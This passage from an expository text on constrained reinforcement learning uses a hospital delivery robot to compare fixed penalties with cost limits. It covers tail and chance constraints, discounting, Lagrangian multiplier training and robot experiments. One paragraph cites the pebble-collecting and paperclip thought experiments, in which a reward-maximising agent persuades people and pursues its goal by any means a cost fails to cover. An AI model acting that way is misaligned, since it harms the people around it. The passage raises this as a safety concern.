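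In the waiting area example, if a cost of 1 stood for an injury, the robot could injure somebody on one trip in five and stay within the limit, gaining one point each time. Injuries within the limit carry no penalty, so the robot would injure people as often as the limit allows.

A designer who believes that no yield can justify harm needs a lexicographic ordering, which compares policies by harm first and considers reward only to break ties. Vamplew and colleagues list this among the goals that no single number can represent. In the example, this ordering would make the robot go round every time. If every useful action carried some risk, it would stop the robot from working, because the robot would have the fewest collisions if it never left the pharmacy.

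A subtler version of the claim is that harm and yield have no common measure. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that accepting the reward hypothesis, which holds that a single reward can express every goal, means giving up goals that are incomparable or incommensurable. But a limit on harm doesn't preserve those goals either. Once the hospital has set the limit at d = 0.2, the rule ranks a policy with 0.2 crossings and a return of 1.2 above one with no crossings and a return of 1.1, so it trades crossings for reward just as a penalty would.

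A limit still caps harm at a level the designer chooses, and extra reward can't raise that cap. If the shortcut through the waiting area were worth a million points, a robot under the limit would take it on only one trip in five, but a robot facing any penalty below 999,999 would take it every time.

Ray and colleagues also argue for a ceiling because safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which a lower value no longer makes the system usefully safer, and the limit marks that point. This is plausible for a tank level, where the middle of the permitted range is hardly safer than a level slightly nearer the edge, but much less plausible for injuries. Reducing collisions from one in a thousand trips to one in ten thousand spares nine out of ten people who would otherwise be hit, but a robot that has met its limit has no incentive to do it.

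### A change in the task reward

Suppose the hospital now raises the reward for cutting through from 2 to 3. The shortcut is then worth two points more than going round, so the penalty at which the robot changes its behaviour rises from 1 to 2. With a penalty of 1.5, which used to prevent every crossing, cutting through now scores 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 and going round scores 1, so the robot crosses on every trip.

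| Rule | Crossings and return when the shortcut pays 2 | Crossings and return when it pays 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 0.5 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 |
| Penalty of 1.5 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 3 |
| Penalty of 2.5 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Limit of 0.2 | 0.2 and 1.2 | 0.2 and 1.4 |

The returns in the table exclude the penalty, so they measure only task reward. Under the limit, the change in reward does not affect the number of crossings, and the robot earns more from the ones it was already making.

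Whether that is an advantage depends on why the reward changed. If the extra point reflects a real benefit, such as the robot now carrying blood for emergency transfusions, the hospital may want more crossings. A penalty of 1.5, if that correctly reflected the disturbance, would lead the robot to make more, while the limit would prevent it. But an engineer may also change the reward for reasons unrelated to benefit, such as doubling all the points to make learning more stable or adding a bonus for moving in the right direction. The penalty is then the wrong size, even though nothing about the patients or the medicines has changed. The limit counts crossings, so it doesn't depend on the units of the reward.

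However, a limit per trip allows ten times as many crossings a day if the robot makes ten times as many trips. The same limit d can be used for a new task, but the robot has to learn a new policy that stays within it.

The cost function may also carry over to new tasks. In Ray and colleagues' example, a reward for assembling one product may be useless for assembling another, while a cost for striking a human is relevant to both. They offer this as a conjecture in reply to critics who say that constraints only move the problem of specifying what people want, from the reward to the cost. They add that methods for learning rewards from human data can learn costs too. The reply is reasonable, but any gaps in the cost function also carry over. For example, if the cost counts only physical contact, a robot can frighten people out of its way in every task without incurring a cost.

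Vamplew and colleagues add that keeping the signals separate lets the agent adapt when people change their priorities. An agent that has recorded the shortcut's reward of 3 and its cost of 1 separately can immediately work out its best action under a new penalty. If it has only received the combined value, 1.5, it cannot recover the two parts. This is harder in tasks with many steps because the recorded values belong to particular policies, and Vamplew and colleagues have in mind agents that learn a set of policies in advance.

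### The right penalty

Supporters of the penalty can answer that a limit often comes down to a penalty anyway. At each setting of ξ, Geibel and Wysotzki's search maximises ξV − ρ. Dividing by ξ doesn't change which policy comes out best, so the search might as well maximise V − ρ/ξ. If the reward and the cost share a discount factor γ, the two sums merge step by step:

V − ρ/ξ = E[ (r₀ − c₀/ξ) + γ(r₁ − c₁/ξ) + γ²(r₂ − c₂/ξ) + … ]

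This is the return of an ordinary MDP with a penalty of 1/ξ for each error. The grid-world search stopped at ξ = 0.64, where the penalty is about 1.56, compared with a reward of 1 for reaching a goal.

Strictly speaking, the grid world didn't meet the condition, because it discounted the reward by a factor of 0.9 per step but didn't discount the cost. An equivalent penalty would have to grow during the run, to about eight times its original size after twenty steps. But Geibel and Wysotzki also trained with a discounted cost and got the same policy, so a fixed penalty of the right size could have produced that policy too.

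The right penalty also gives the best return achievable within the limit. With the shortcut at its original reward of 2, that penalty is 1, and the highest penalised score is 1. Adding back the penalty on the 0.2 crossings that the hospital allows gives 1 + 1 × 0.2 = 1.2, the return of the best feasible policy. Linear programming duality guarantees that such a penalty exists for every finite CMDP with a feasible policy, and algorithms that adjust a multiplier λ search for it during training.

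Knowing the right penalty isn't enough to find the policy, however. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that it is. At a penalty of 1, every policy in the example has the same score, including the best feasible policy and the one that crosses on every trip, which has five times the permitted cost. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic solution, so a standard solver may return either of the two deterministic policies, and neither is the one the hospital needs.

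Szepesvári compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often, every strategy breaks even, but only playing them equally often is safe against an opponent who can adapt. Similarly, the solution of a CMDP has to be a policy that leaves no reason to change the penalty. Crossing on every trip is not a solution, because it would be a reason to raise the penalty.

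### Deciding by a coin flip

A robot that decides at random whether to disturb a roomful of patients is hard to defend to them. Szepesvári grants that in many applications randomisation is "just too hard to sell". If a website chooses at random what each visitor sees, people will ask who is accountable and what the explanation is, and he expects the same of autonomous driving. Carefully controlled pseudorandom numbers can make the choices reproducible, but they don't explain them. Geibel and Wysotzki used only deterministic policies, both for efficiency and to keep the agent's behaviour predictable.

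The policy needs little randomness, though. Szepesvári cites a result from Altman's book that a finite CMDP with n constraints always has an optimal policy that randomises in at most n states. With one limit and fifty waiting areas, the robot would cut through the areas where crossing saves the most time, go round those where it saves the least, and choose at random in at most one, where the allowance runs out.

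Giving up randomness can greatly lower the return. In the waiting area, the only deterministic policy within the limit is always to go round, which lowers the return from 1.2 to 1. Szepesvári notes that the loss can be as large as the difference between the best and the worst policy. Even finding out whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. He proves this by turning a known hard problem, finding a route that visits every point of a network exactly once, into a CMDP whose limits only such a route can meet.

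Ruling out random policies also weakens the case for the penalty, because there are then cases where no penalty can do what a limit does. Suppose the robot has a third option, skirting the edge of the waiting area, with a reward of 1.15 and a cost of 0.2. Without coin flips, this is the best way to meet the limit, since going round earns only 1. But no penalty makes the robot choose it. With a penalty below about 1.06, cutting through scores higher than skirting, and with one above 0.75, going round does, so at least one of them always beats it. Vamplew and colleagues describe the general problem, which is that no weighted sum will favour a solution in a concave part of the curve of best trade-offs. Geibel and Wysotzki's search relies on a weighted sum, so it would miss the third option too.

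A stronger objection to limits is that the behaviour they allow from one starting state can depend on how often the agent starts in others. Suppose half of the robot's trips start from a ward whose route avoids the waiting area, and so have no crossings. The same average of 0.2 now allows the robot to cut through on 40 per cent of the trips that do reach the area. Patients there can see twice as many crossings on those trips as before, although nothing else has changed for them. In an ordinary MDP, one deterministic policy is best from every starting state. Szepesvári uses a two-state CMDP to show that under a constraint the best policy can depend on how often the agent starts in each state. A penalty never has this effect. Geibel and Wysotzki's rule that every starting state of interest must meet the limit separately removes much of the problem, and designers who care about who bears the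 risk can also choose stricter kinds of limit.

### Can one number express every goal?

The dispute over penalties reflects a more general one about rewards. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that all the abilities we associate with intelligence serve to maximise reward. In their reply, Vamplew and colleagues quote them as saying that a single number can represent "weighted combinations of objectives", and that a solution to the general problem will also solve special cases such as problems with several objectives.

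Vamplew and colleagues think this is backwards, because a single reward is a special case of multiple rewards. Szepesvári similarly says that every MDP is a CMDP with no constraints. They are clearly right by definition, but that doesn't settle which problem researchers should work on. Szepesvári recommends understanding the simpler MDPs first, partly because methods for them turn out to be useful inside methods for CMDPs.

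Vamplew and colleagues also worry about safety. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that gets a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects, and that learns to use tools, persuade people to help and set up a corporation to collect more. They present this as a route to general intelligence, but Vamplew and colleagues think it looks much like the thought experiment in which a superintelligent agent enslaves humanity to make paperclips. A cost with a limit would only partly solve the problem, because the agent would still maximise pebbles by any means the cost didn't cover.

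Several results show that an ordinary reward cannot express some goals. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, considered rewards that depend only on the agent's latest experience. One of their counterexamples has two states and two actions, and the task is to take a different action in each state, no matter which action goes with which state. Any reward that makes both of these policies optimal must make both actions optimal in each state, so the policies that repeat an action are optimal too. A limit on cost connects choices in a similar way, since cost incurred in one place uses up the allowance for another.

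Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, show that a reward that stays the same over time cannot capture the goals of convex MDPs, a class that includes constrained MDPs. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, examine whether rewards can capture the goals of multi-objective tasks, risk-sensitive tasks, and modal tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does.

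In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) instead identified the exact conditions a goal must meet for a reward to express it. They treat a goal as a ranking of lotteries over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. Four of the conditions are the axioms of expected-utility theory, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's account of rational choice. The ranking must cover every pair of lotteries, contain no cycles, and satisfy two further axioms called independence and continuity. The fifth condition concerns how delay affects the ranking. They prove that a reward on single steps, with a discount that may vary from step to step, can reproduce the ranking if and only if all five conditions hold.

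A limit breaks two of them. Bowling and colleagues show this with an environment that has four possible histories, but the waiting area example is enough to show it. Suppose the hospital ranks policies within the limit above policies outside it, and ranks those within the limit by their return.

Independence requires that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, leaves their order unchanged. The hospital ranks going round above cutting through, because always cutting through exceeds the limit. Suppose each option is used on one trip in five, and the vehicle goes round on the other four. The first mixture is still going round, with a return of 1. The second mixture cuts through on one trip in five, which meets the limit and has a return of 1.2, so the hospital ranks it above the first, reversing the original order.

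Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Suppose policy A crosses on one trip in five, the most the limit allows, while B goes round and C cuts through. A alone is better than B, but adding any amount of C puts the mixture over the limit and makes it worse than B. No mixture is exactly as good as B, so continuity fails.

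The failure of independence can give a robot a reason to abandon its plan partway through. Before the coin flip, the robot's plan has an expected cost of 0.2. If the coin comes up for cutting through, the expected cost from then on is 1, five times the limit. A robot that checked the limit again after the flip would have to go round, and if it always did so, it would never cross. The limit makes sense only as a rule that the designer applies from the start to a whole series of trips. A robot with a fixed penalty has no reason to change its plan after the flip.

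Szepesvári concludes that the reward hypothesis is limiting for anyone whose problem has constraints of this kind. Bowling and colleagues say that constrained MDPs do not always fit their notion of goals and purposes, which leaves open whether the problem is the constraint or the notion. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise says that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes".

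For the hospital, it may not matter who is right. Suppose its preferences obey every axiom, so that a correct penalty per crossing exists. The moral claim about harm and yield then no longer supports even a ceiling on crossings, since a large enough benefit would justify any number of them. The claims about unknown risk and changing rewards are unaffected, because they concern what the designer knows, not what the hospital wants. The designer still has to know the correct penalty in the units of the robot's reward, and small mistakes near the break-even point have large effects. If the shortcut earns a reward of 2, setting the penalty at 0.9 instead of the correct 1.1 makes the robot cross on every trip instead of never. By comparison, setting the limit at 0.25 instead of the correct 0.2 adds one crossing in twenty trips.

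## The cost limit: what staying within it promises

A limit of 0.2 crossings per trip restricts only the average. The delivery robot can meet it by cutting through the waiting area once every fifth trip, or by driving back and forth among the patients twenty times on one trip in a hundred. A designer who wants to prevent the second pattern must limit something other than the average.

### The main forms of limit

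Let C be the total cost of one episode, which is a single run of the task, such as one trip:

C = c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …

The cost return J_C is the average of C over all the episodes a policy could produce. The table lists this limit and the main alternatives. In the table, ε is a small probability that the designer chooses.

| What the designer limits | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Expected total cost | E[C] ≤ d |
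| Tail of the total cost | CVaR_ε(C) ≤ d |
| Probability of an excessive total | P(C > d) ≤ ε |
| Probability of ever entering an unsafe state | P(some s_t is unsafe) ≤ ε |
| Total cost in every episode | P(C ≤ d) = 1 |
| Cost at every step | P(c_t ≤ d_t) = 1 for every t |

CVaR stands for conditional value at risk, which is roughly the average cost of the worst episodes. With ε = 0.1, it is the average over the worst tenth. The definition starts from the value at risk, VaR_ε, the smallest amount that C exceeds with a probability of at most ε. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, give the formula

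CVaR_ε(C) = min over η of ( η + E[max(C − η, 0)] / ε )

The minimum occurs at η = VaR_ε, so CVaR is the value at risk plus the average amount by which the worst episodes exceed it.

Each of those worst episodes costs at least VaR_ε, so their average, CVaR, is at least VaR_ε too. If CVaR is within d, then VaR is as well, and C exceeds d with a probability of at most ε. A limit on CVaR therefore implies the probability limit in the next row. The probability limit does not imply the CVaR limit, because it does not depend on how far C exceeds d. If the hospital allows more than one crossing on at most 1 per cent of trips, the robot that crosses twenty times on one trip in a hundred complies, and so would a robot that crossed two thousand times on such a trip. The first robot's CVaR at ε = 0.01 is 20, so it violates a CVaR limit of 1.

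Control engineers call the limit on ever entering an unsafe state a joint chance constraint, because a single probability covers all the steps. The last two requirements must hold with probability 1, or "almost surely". In the last row, the limit can change over time. Wachi and colleagues give the example of a speed limit that changes during a drive. A weaker version of this requirement caps only the average cost at each step, E[c_t] ≤ d_t, so individual episodes can still exceed the cap.

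### How the limits relate

A limit on the probability of any unsafe step is hard to enforce directly, because the probability is not a sum of separate costs. Wachi and colleagues show how the ordinary kind of limit can stand in for it. If each unsafe step costs 1 and there is no discounting, then

P(some step is unsafe) ≤ P(s₀ is unsafe) + P(s₁ is unsafe) + … = E[number of unsafe steps]

The inequality holds because an episode with at least one unsafe step adds 1 to the count of bad episodes and at least 1 to the count of unsafe steps. Keeping the expected number of unsafe steps below 0.01 therefore keeps the probability of any unsafe step below 0.01.

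This substitute can be much stricter than the designer intended. Suppose the robot enters the forbidden zone by the operating theatre on one trip in 1,000 and stays for ten steps. The probability of entering is 0.001, but the expected number of unsafe steps is 0.01. A limit of 0.005 would therefore reject the policy, even though its probability of entering is only a fifth of that limit. The two numbers agree if the episode ends at the first unsafe step, as it did in Geibel and Wysotzki's method.

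A limit on the total in every episode is equivalent to a limit at every step. Without discounting, the per-step version is

c_t ≤ d − (c₀ + c₁ + … + c_{t−1})

The right-hand side is the remaining budget, and no step's cost may exceed it. The equivalence requires nonnegative costs, because a negative cost would let the robot exceed the budget and get back under it later.

Wachi and colleagues also prove that a limit on the expected total can be written as a limit on the expected cost at each step. Each step's limit is the expected remaining budget, which depends on the policy, so a designer can't set it before training. Limits fixed in advance would be stricter. For example, if a designer splits a limit of 0.2 over two steps into 0.1 for each, a policy with an expected cost of 0.2 on the first step and none on the second becomes infeasible.

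According to Wachi and colleagues, limits that must hold with probability 1 usually produce safer behaviour and less reward than limits on average cost. The available software also influences the choice of limit. Wachi and colleagues found that the widely used open-source libraries mostly implement two forms, a limit on the expected total cost and a limit on the total cost in each episode.

### An average of five and a maximum of five

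*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) compares these two forms in a task with one state and two actions. Going left earns a reward of 1, causes one unit of damage and leaves the agent where it was. Going right ends the episode.

Suppose the designer limits the expected damage to 5. An agent that chooses left with probability p goes left p/(1 − p) times on average, so the best it can do within the limit is p = 5/6. The probability that it goes left more than five times is

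(5/6)⁶ ≈ 0.335

so about a third of episodes exceed 5 units of damage. One episode in six has no damage at all, and about one in fifty has more than 20.

If the designer instead limits the damage in every episode to 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right. Its average damage and return are both 5, the same as before, so it is also optimal under the expected limit. Training with an expected limit doesn't favor it over other optimal policies, however. An agent that sees only the current state can't follow this policy, because the state looks the same after one unit of damage as after five. The policy needs the remaining budget as an extra input. Without that input, the only policy that satisfies the every-episode limit is to go right immediately.

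For an agent that can't count, each form of limit allows a different amount of damage, shown below for d = 5 and ε = 0.1.

| Limit | Largest average damage, equal to the return |
|---|---|
| Expected damage at most 5 | 5.00 |
| More than 5 in at most a tenth of episodes | 2.14 |
| CVaR at most 5 | 1.21 |
| At most 5 in every episode | 0 |

Castellano and colleagues also tried a version in which going left causes damage only 60 per cent of the time. An agent that counts the damage can keep going left until it has taken five units, so it earns at least 5 in every episode. On average it earns 5/0.6, or about 8.3, which again equals the best return under the expected limit.

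The stricter limit doesn't lower the return here because the agent can incur cost in small amounts. In the waiting area, however, a single crossing incurs a cost of 1, so a limit of 0.2 on every trip rules out crossing and lowers the return from 1.2 to 1.

### Late danger and the discount factor

Discounting can make a cost limit much weaker than it seems. With γ = 0.99, a cost of 1 at step 500 adds only about 0.007 to the total. A robot that hit somebody at step 500 of every trip would therefore have a cost return of about 0.007 and meet a limit of 0.01. A hospital manager would probably read that limit as one collision in a hundred trips.

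A discounted limit on every episode has the same weakness. Wachi and colleagues' version divides the remaining budget by γ after each step, so the budget grows while the robot incurs no cost. With γ = 0.99 and a starting budget of 0.5, the limit forbids a collision with a cost of 1 during the first 69 steps and permits it after that. If the robot has still incurred no cost by step 500, its budget is about 76.

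Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how much discounting weakens a limit on the probability of ever being unsafe. For an episode of n steps, they charge 1 − ε/n for an unsafe step and −ε/n for a safe one, and require the expected total to be at most zero. Without discounting, this is the same as requiring at most ε unsafe steps on average, so the probability of any unsafe step is at most ε. With discounting, the guarantee becomes

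P(some step is unsafe) ≤ ε · κ, where κ = (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γⁿ⁻¹) / n

For episodes of 500 steps, κ is about 30 at γ = 0.99 and about 1.3 at γ = 0.999. At γ = 0.99, a designer who aims for a 1 per cent chance of an unsafe episode could therefore get about 30 per cent if the policy's danger all comes on the last step.

The designer could leave costs undiscounted, but Mestres and colleagues found that discounting worked better in practice. Discounting also helps with some theoretical guarantees. Tangri and Calliess bound how far a single policy update can overshoot the limit, using a bound that contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)². That factor is 10,000 at γ = 0.99 and a million at γ = 0.999, so a discount factor that gives late danger substantial weight makes the guarantee for each update much weaker, unless the updates also become smaller. Alternatively, the designer can keep the discount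 and divide ε by κ, which restores the original guarantee but rules out some policies that were safe enough. With either approach, the designer can still measure the undiscounted cost when testing the finished policy.

### Estimating the tail

Tail limits are hard to train with because the worst episodes are rare. If ε is 0.01 and each update uses 100 episodes, CVaR is estimated from a single episode. Tangri and Calliess show that estimates based on CVaR, or on counting the episodes that exceed the limit, become unstable as ε gets smaller.

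Their method, Canary, uses the mean μ and variance σ² of the total cost, which it can estimate from all the episodes. It relies on Cantelli's inequality, which limits how much of any distribution can lie far above its mean:

P(C ≥ d) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (d − μ)²), for μ below d

Canary requires the right-hand side to be at most ε. For ε = 0.01, the mean has to be about ten standard deviations below the limit. If the costs followed a normal distribution, 2.3 standard deviations would be enough. The margin is larger because the guarantee holds for every distribution with the same mean and variance.

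Every policy that meets this condition also meets the CVaR limit, and therefore the probability limit. In the two-action task, an agent that can't count could have an average damage of only 0.94, compared with 1.21 under the CVaR limit and 2.14 under the probability limit.

Tangri and Calliess report that Canary was the only method they tested that reliably kept to the probability limit during training in all three of their environments. That suits a designer who mainly wants to stay within the limit. But Canary is designed to aim well below the limit, so the result doesn't show that it makes the best use of the risk the limit allows.

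In *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) instead model the shape of the tail. Their method, EVO, fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which episodes exceed the average cost. Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare large events, shows that this distribution fits the excess over a sufficiently high threshold. EVO uses the fitted curve to calculate a safety margin q and requires J_C + q ≤ d. The average is not an especially high threshold, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the fit can be poor when extreme costs are close to ordinary ones.

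EVO was tested on simulated robots that had to avoid obstacles or keep to a speed limit, with a cost limit of 25 and episodes of up to 1,000 steps. In the navigation tasks, EVO's first policies exceeded the cost limit, but it soon brought the cost below the limit and kept it there. Its return was similar to that of CPO, which exceeded the cost limit in one of the tasks. EVO also met other cost limits between 0 and 35.

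Gao and colleagues describe these results as "zero constraint violations", meaning that the cost stayed under 25. If each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, a robot can spend 24 steps of every episode in a hazard and still have zero violations in this sense.

### A humanoid and a drone

Mestres and colleagues applied a probabilistic limit to real robots. They trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to walk, squat and crawl, and a small Crazyflie drone to fly between targets without hitting obstacles. For walking, a state was safe if the robot's base was at least 0.67 metres high, its body did not tilt too far and its centre of pressure stayed within the area covered by its feet. The other movements had height limits, such as keeping the base and head below 0.2 metres while crawling.

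Mestres and colleagues wanted to limit the probability that an episode contained any unsafe state, but training on this probability directly tended to stall. They suspect that the signal was too sparse, since it gives only one yes or no for a whole episode. They therefore trained on the expected total cost described earlier, a substitution that Wachi and colleagues had analysed. They also made the cost rise smoothly as the robot approached the edge of the safe region.

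Mestres and colleagues compared their method with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard learning algorithm that has no cost limit. With the same task reward, PPO broke the safety conditions much more often in all three humanoid tasks. For squatting, they also tested other safe methods. Their method was safer than CPO and earned more reward, and it was safer than PPO-Lagrangian at nearly the same reward.

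On squatting, PPO with a penalty for unsafe states did about as well as the method of Mestres and colleagues, provided the penalty had the right weight. They found that the right weight depended heavily on the task and saw no clear way to choose it beforehand. With the drone, PPO already had penalties for flying too close to obstacles, but it still earned more reward by committing more violations, and larger penalties made training unstable. The researchers concede that more careful tuning might have helped. The experiments therefore support the practical argument that a limit is easier to set than a penalty weight, but they give little reason to think that a limit produces better behaviour than a well-chosen penalty.

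The trained policies also worked on the physical robots without further training, and the real drone avoided two approaching obstacles. A demonstration like this can't confirm that the probability of a collision is small.

The theory also offers only limited support. Mestres and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the cost stays close to its limit throughout training, but only if the updates are small enough and each uses a minimum number of episodes, which grows with the number of parameters in the policy. Their experiments met neither condition. The guarantee also depends on errors in the estimated costs, for which they have no tight bounds. They say the robots were safer in practice than the theory guarantees.

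### Three objections from 2015

García and Fernández listed three drawbacks of constrained methods in their survey. The threshold is hard to choose, the methods do not prevent fatal events in the short term, and they measure risk by the return or its variance, which is unsuitable for most dangerous tasks. In the decade since, researchers have addressed some of these drawbacks more than others.

The objection to measuring risk by the return does not apply to a separate cost. In the feed tank, an overflow left the return unchanged but counted toward the cost. Geibel and Wysotzki had published this method ten years before the survey, so the objection applied more to the constraints García and Fernández had collected than to constraints in general.

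The objection about fatal events still applies to any limit on an average. If the hospital allows one collision in a thousand trips, that collision may happen on the first trip and kill somebody. Limits on the tail or on the probability of an accident can make fatal collisions rarer, but they don't rule them out. To do that, a limit must hold with probability 1 and allow no fatal events.

A per-step limit of this kind requires a lot of foresight. A robot moving at full speed two metres from a patient has zero cost because it has touched nobody, but it may already be too close to stop in time. To keep the cost at zero on every later step, the robot has to brake early enough, which requires knowing its stopping distance.

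García and Fernández's objection is most serious during training. Wachi and colleagues observe that algorithms for per-step limits usually try to stay within them from the start of training. Algorithms for limits on total cost usually reach the required level only once training has settled, so their guarantee does little to protect people who share a corridor with a robot that is still learning.

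The threshold is still hard to choose in the newer forms. With a limit on the tail or on the probability of an excessive total, the designer must set ε as well as d. But the probability of an accident is easier to discuss with the people who bear the risk than a limit of 25 on a discounted sum.

### Zero, and limits that nothing can meet

A limit of zero seems to avoid the problem, and it removes most of the differences between the forms. If costs are never negative, their average can be zero only if they are zero at every step of every episode, apart from events with probability zero, so the CVaR is zero too. Discounting can no longer bring a positive cost within the limit, because even 0.007 is more than zero. The exception is a limit on a probability, which still allows some unsafe episodes unless ε is also zero.

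However, a limit of zero rules out small risks as well as large ones. In the corridor, it excludes both the patient policy and the hurried one, and if every route to the ward carries some risk, the robot has to stay in the pharmacy. Training may also fail to find a policy that meets the limit even when one exists, as happened with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian in He and colleagues' tests.

Castellano and colleagues show how to find out whether a limit on every episode is achievable. For each state and action, they define the minimal budget k(s, a) as the least damage the agent must be prepared to accept if it takes that action and then acts as safely as possible. It satisfies

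k(s, a) = max over possible s′ of ( D(s, a, s′) + min over a′ of k(s′, a′) )

where D is 1 if the move to s′ can cause damage and 0 otherwise. Starting with k = 0 everywhere and applying the formula repeatedly gives the answer. If the designer's budget is smaller than k for every action in the starting state, no policy can guarantee to stay within it.

The formula depends only on whether an event is possible, not on how likely it is. Castellano and colleagues therefore argue that an agent can learn the minimal budget from few samples, since it has to detect each event only once. When accidents are rare, however, their own bound requires many samples. For a problem with 100 states and 4 actions, where the rarest event has a probability of one in 10,000, it requires about 143,000 trials of every action in every state for 95 per cent confidence. Some of those trials would be accidents, so they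 would have to be run in a simulator.

When a limit applies to expected cost, an agent that can do nothing at no cost can meet any limit, but the resulting policy may be useless. Suppose the hospital sets the limit at one collision in 20,000 assigned trips, half the rate of the patient policy. The robot may also stay in the pharmacy, at no cost and no reward. If the patient policy is the safest way to deliver, the robot can meet the limit exactly by making only half of its assigned trips, chosen at random, but then half the medicines never arrive. A limit on collisions per delivery would not allow this.

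A limit can also be temporarily out of reach because training starts from a bad policy and changes it only a little at a time. Canary then ignores the reward. If no policy within reach of the next update has a low enough average cost, it lowers the average as far as it can. If the average is low enough but the tail is too heavy, it reduces the tail. It returns to the reward once both conditions can be met. This is sensible when the problem is temporary, but if no policy can meet the limit, the same rule would keep lowering the cost and never start on the task.

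Finally, a stricter limit is harder to check. To be 95 per cent confident that the collision rate is below one in 1,000 trips, the hospital would need about 3,000 independent test trips without a collision. For a limit of one in 10,000, it would need about 30,000.

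## The multiplier: pricing the cost during training

A limit defines which policies are acceptable, but the learning algorithm still needs a way to find one. The most common method penalizes the agent for its cost and adjusts the penalty during training. For the delivery robot, the multiplier, λ, is the penalty for each crossing of the waiting area. It rises when the robot crosses more often than the hospital allows and falls when it crosses less often.

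### From a limit to a price

The method starts from a function called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ · (J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

Suppose the designer picks a policy and an opponent then picks λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy breaks the limit, the bracket is positive, and the opponent can push L towards minus infinity by raising λ. If it meets the limit, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves L equal to the return. So the policy that achieves the highest L against this opponent is the one with the highest return among those that meet the limit.

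Training reverses the order by fixing λ first and then looking for the policy with the highest L. This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward r − λc, provided that reward and cost share a discount factor, because the λd term is the same for every policy. The highest value of L at a given λ is the dual function, D(λ). It is an upper bound on the best feasible return, because L is at least J_R for any feasible policy. The smallest value of D is the tightest such bound.

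In the waiting area, a robot that cuts through with probability p has J_R = 1 + p and J_C = p, so with the limit at 0.2,

L = 1 + p − λ(p − 0.2)

The best policy always cuts through when λ is below 1, giving D(λ) = 2 − 0.8λ, and always goes round when λ is above 1, giving D(λ) = 1 + 0.2λ. D is lowest at λ = 1, where it equals 1.2, the return of the best feasible policy.

The slope of D is d − J_C, using the cost return of the policy that is best at the current λ. Moving λ downhill with step size η gives the update

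λ ← max(0, λ + η · (J_C − d))

This is dual descent, or dual ascent in papers that state the problem as a minimisation.

### The training loop

Most algorithms of this kind repeat five steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the reward and the cost of each step separately.
2. Fit a reward critic to the rewards and a cost critic to the costs.
3. Use the critics to estimate two advantages for each recorded action. The reward advantage, A_R(s, a) = Q_R(s, a) − V_R(s), is how much more reward the action brings than the policy's average choice in that state. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the cost advantage A_C in the same way.
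4. Change the policy so that actions with a high A_R − λA_C become more likely.
5. Estimate J_C from the recorded episodes and update λ.

PPO-Lagrangian, one of the two algorithms in He and colleagues' tests, uses PPO for the fourth step. When there are several costs, each gets its own critic and multiplier. The version for teams of agents in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (2021) gives every agent its own set of critics and multipliers.

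Suppose the robot cuts through on half its trips. Its average reward is 1.5 and its average cost is 0.5, so cutting through has a reward advantage of 0.5 and a cost advantage of 0.5. At λ = 0.4 the combined advantage is 0.3, and the robot learns to cut through more often. At λ = 1.5 it is −0.25, and the robot learns to do so less often. At λ = 1, the correct value, it is zero, so nothing pushes the robot to change its policy, even though it cuts through far more often than the limit allows.

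Some algorithms use a single critic for r − λc, which has to relearn its values after every change in λ. Because λ may change quickly, *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) uses separate critics for reward and cost. These avoid the relearning for the reason Vamplew and colleagues gave for keeping the signals apart. The paper also divides the combined objective by 1 + λ, since a large λ would otherwise make the policy updates so big that learning becomes unstable.

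The fifth step can use measured or predicted costs. The standard method that *SGPC* builds on updates λ using the cost critic's predictions for stored states, so a critic that underestimates cost also keeps λ too low. *SGPC* partly corrects for the critic's error in its own safety check by subtracting the average gap between the predictions and the costs measured in recent episodes. It describes this correction as a heuristic because the two averages cover different states and different stretches of an episode.

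Measured costs can also solve part of the discounting problem. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) trains the policy on a discounted cost, which a critic can learn, but updates λ from the original constraint, measured over whole episodes. A collision at step 500 then raises λ as much as one at step 5, although the policy still gets a weaker learning signal from the later collision.

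### Thirteen rounds of crossing

Suppose λ starts at 0 with a step size of 0.1, and in every round the robot learns the best policy for the current λ. λ rises by 0.1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.08 per round while the robot always cuts through, and falls by 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 per round while it always goes around. If the two actions tie, the robot goes around.

| Round | λ during the round | Robot's policy | Change in λ after each round |
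|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 13 | 0 rising to 0.96 | always cuts through | +0.08 |
| 14 to 16 | 1.04 falling to 1.00 | always goes round | −0.02 |
| 17 | 0.98 | always cuts through | +0.08 |
| 18 to 21 | 1.06 falling to 1.00 | always goes round | −0.02 |
| 22 | 0.98 | always cuts through | +0.08 |

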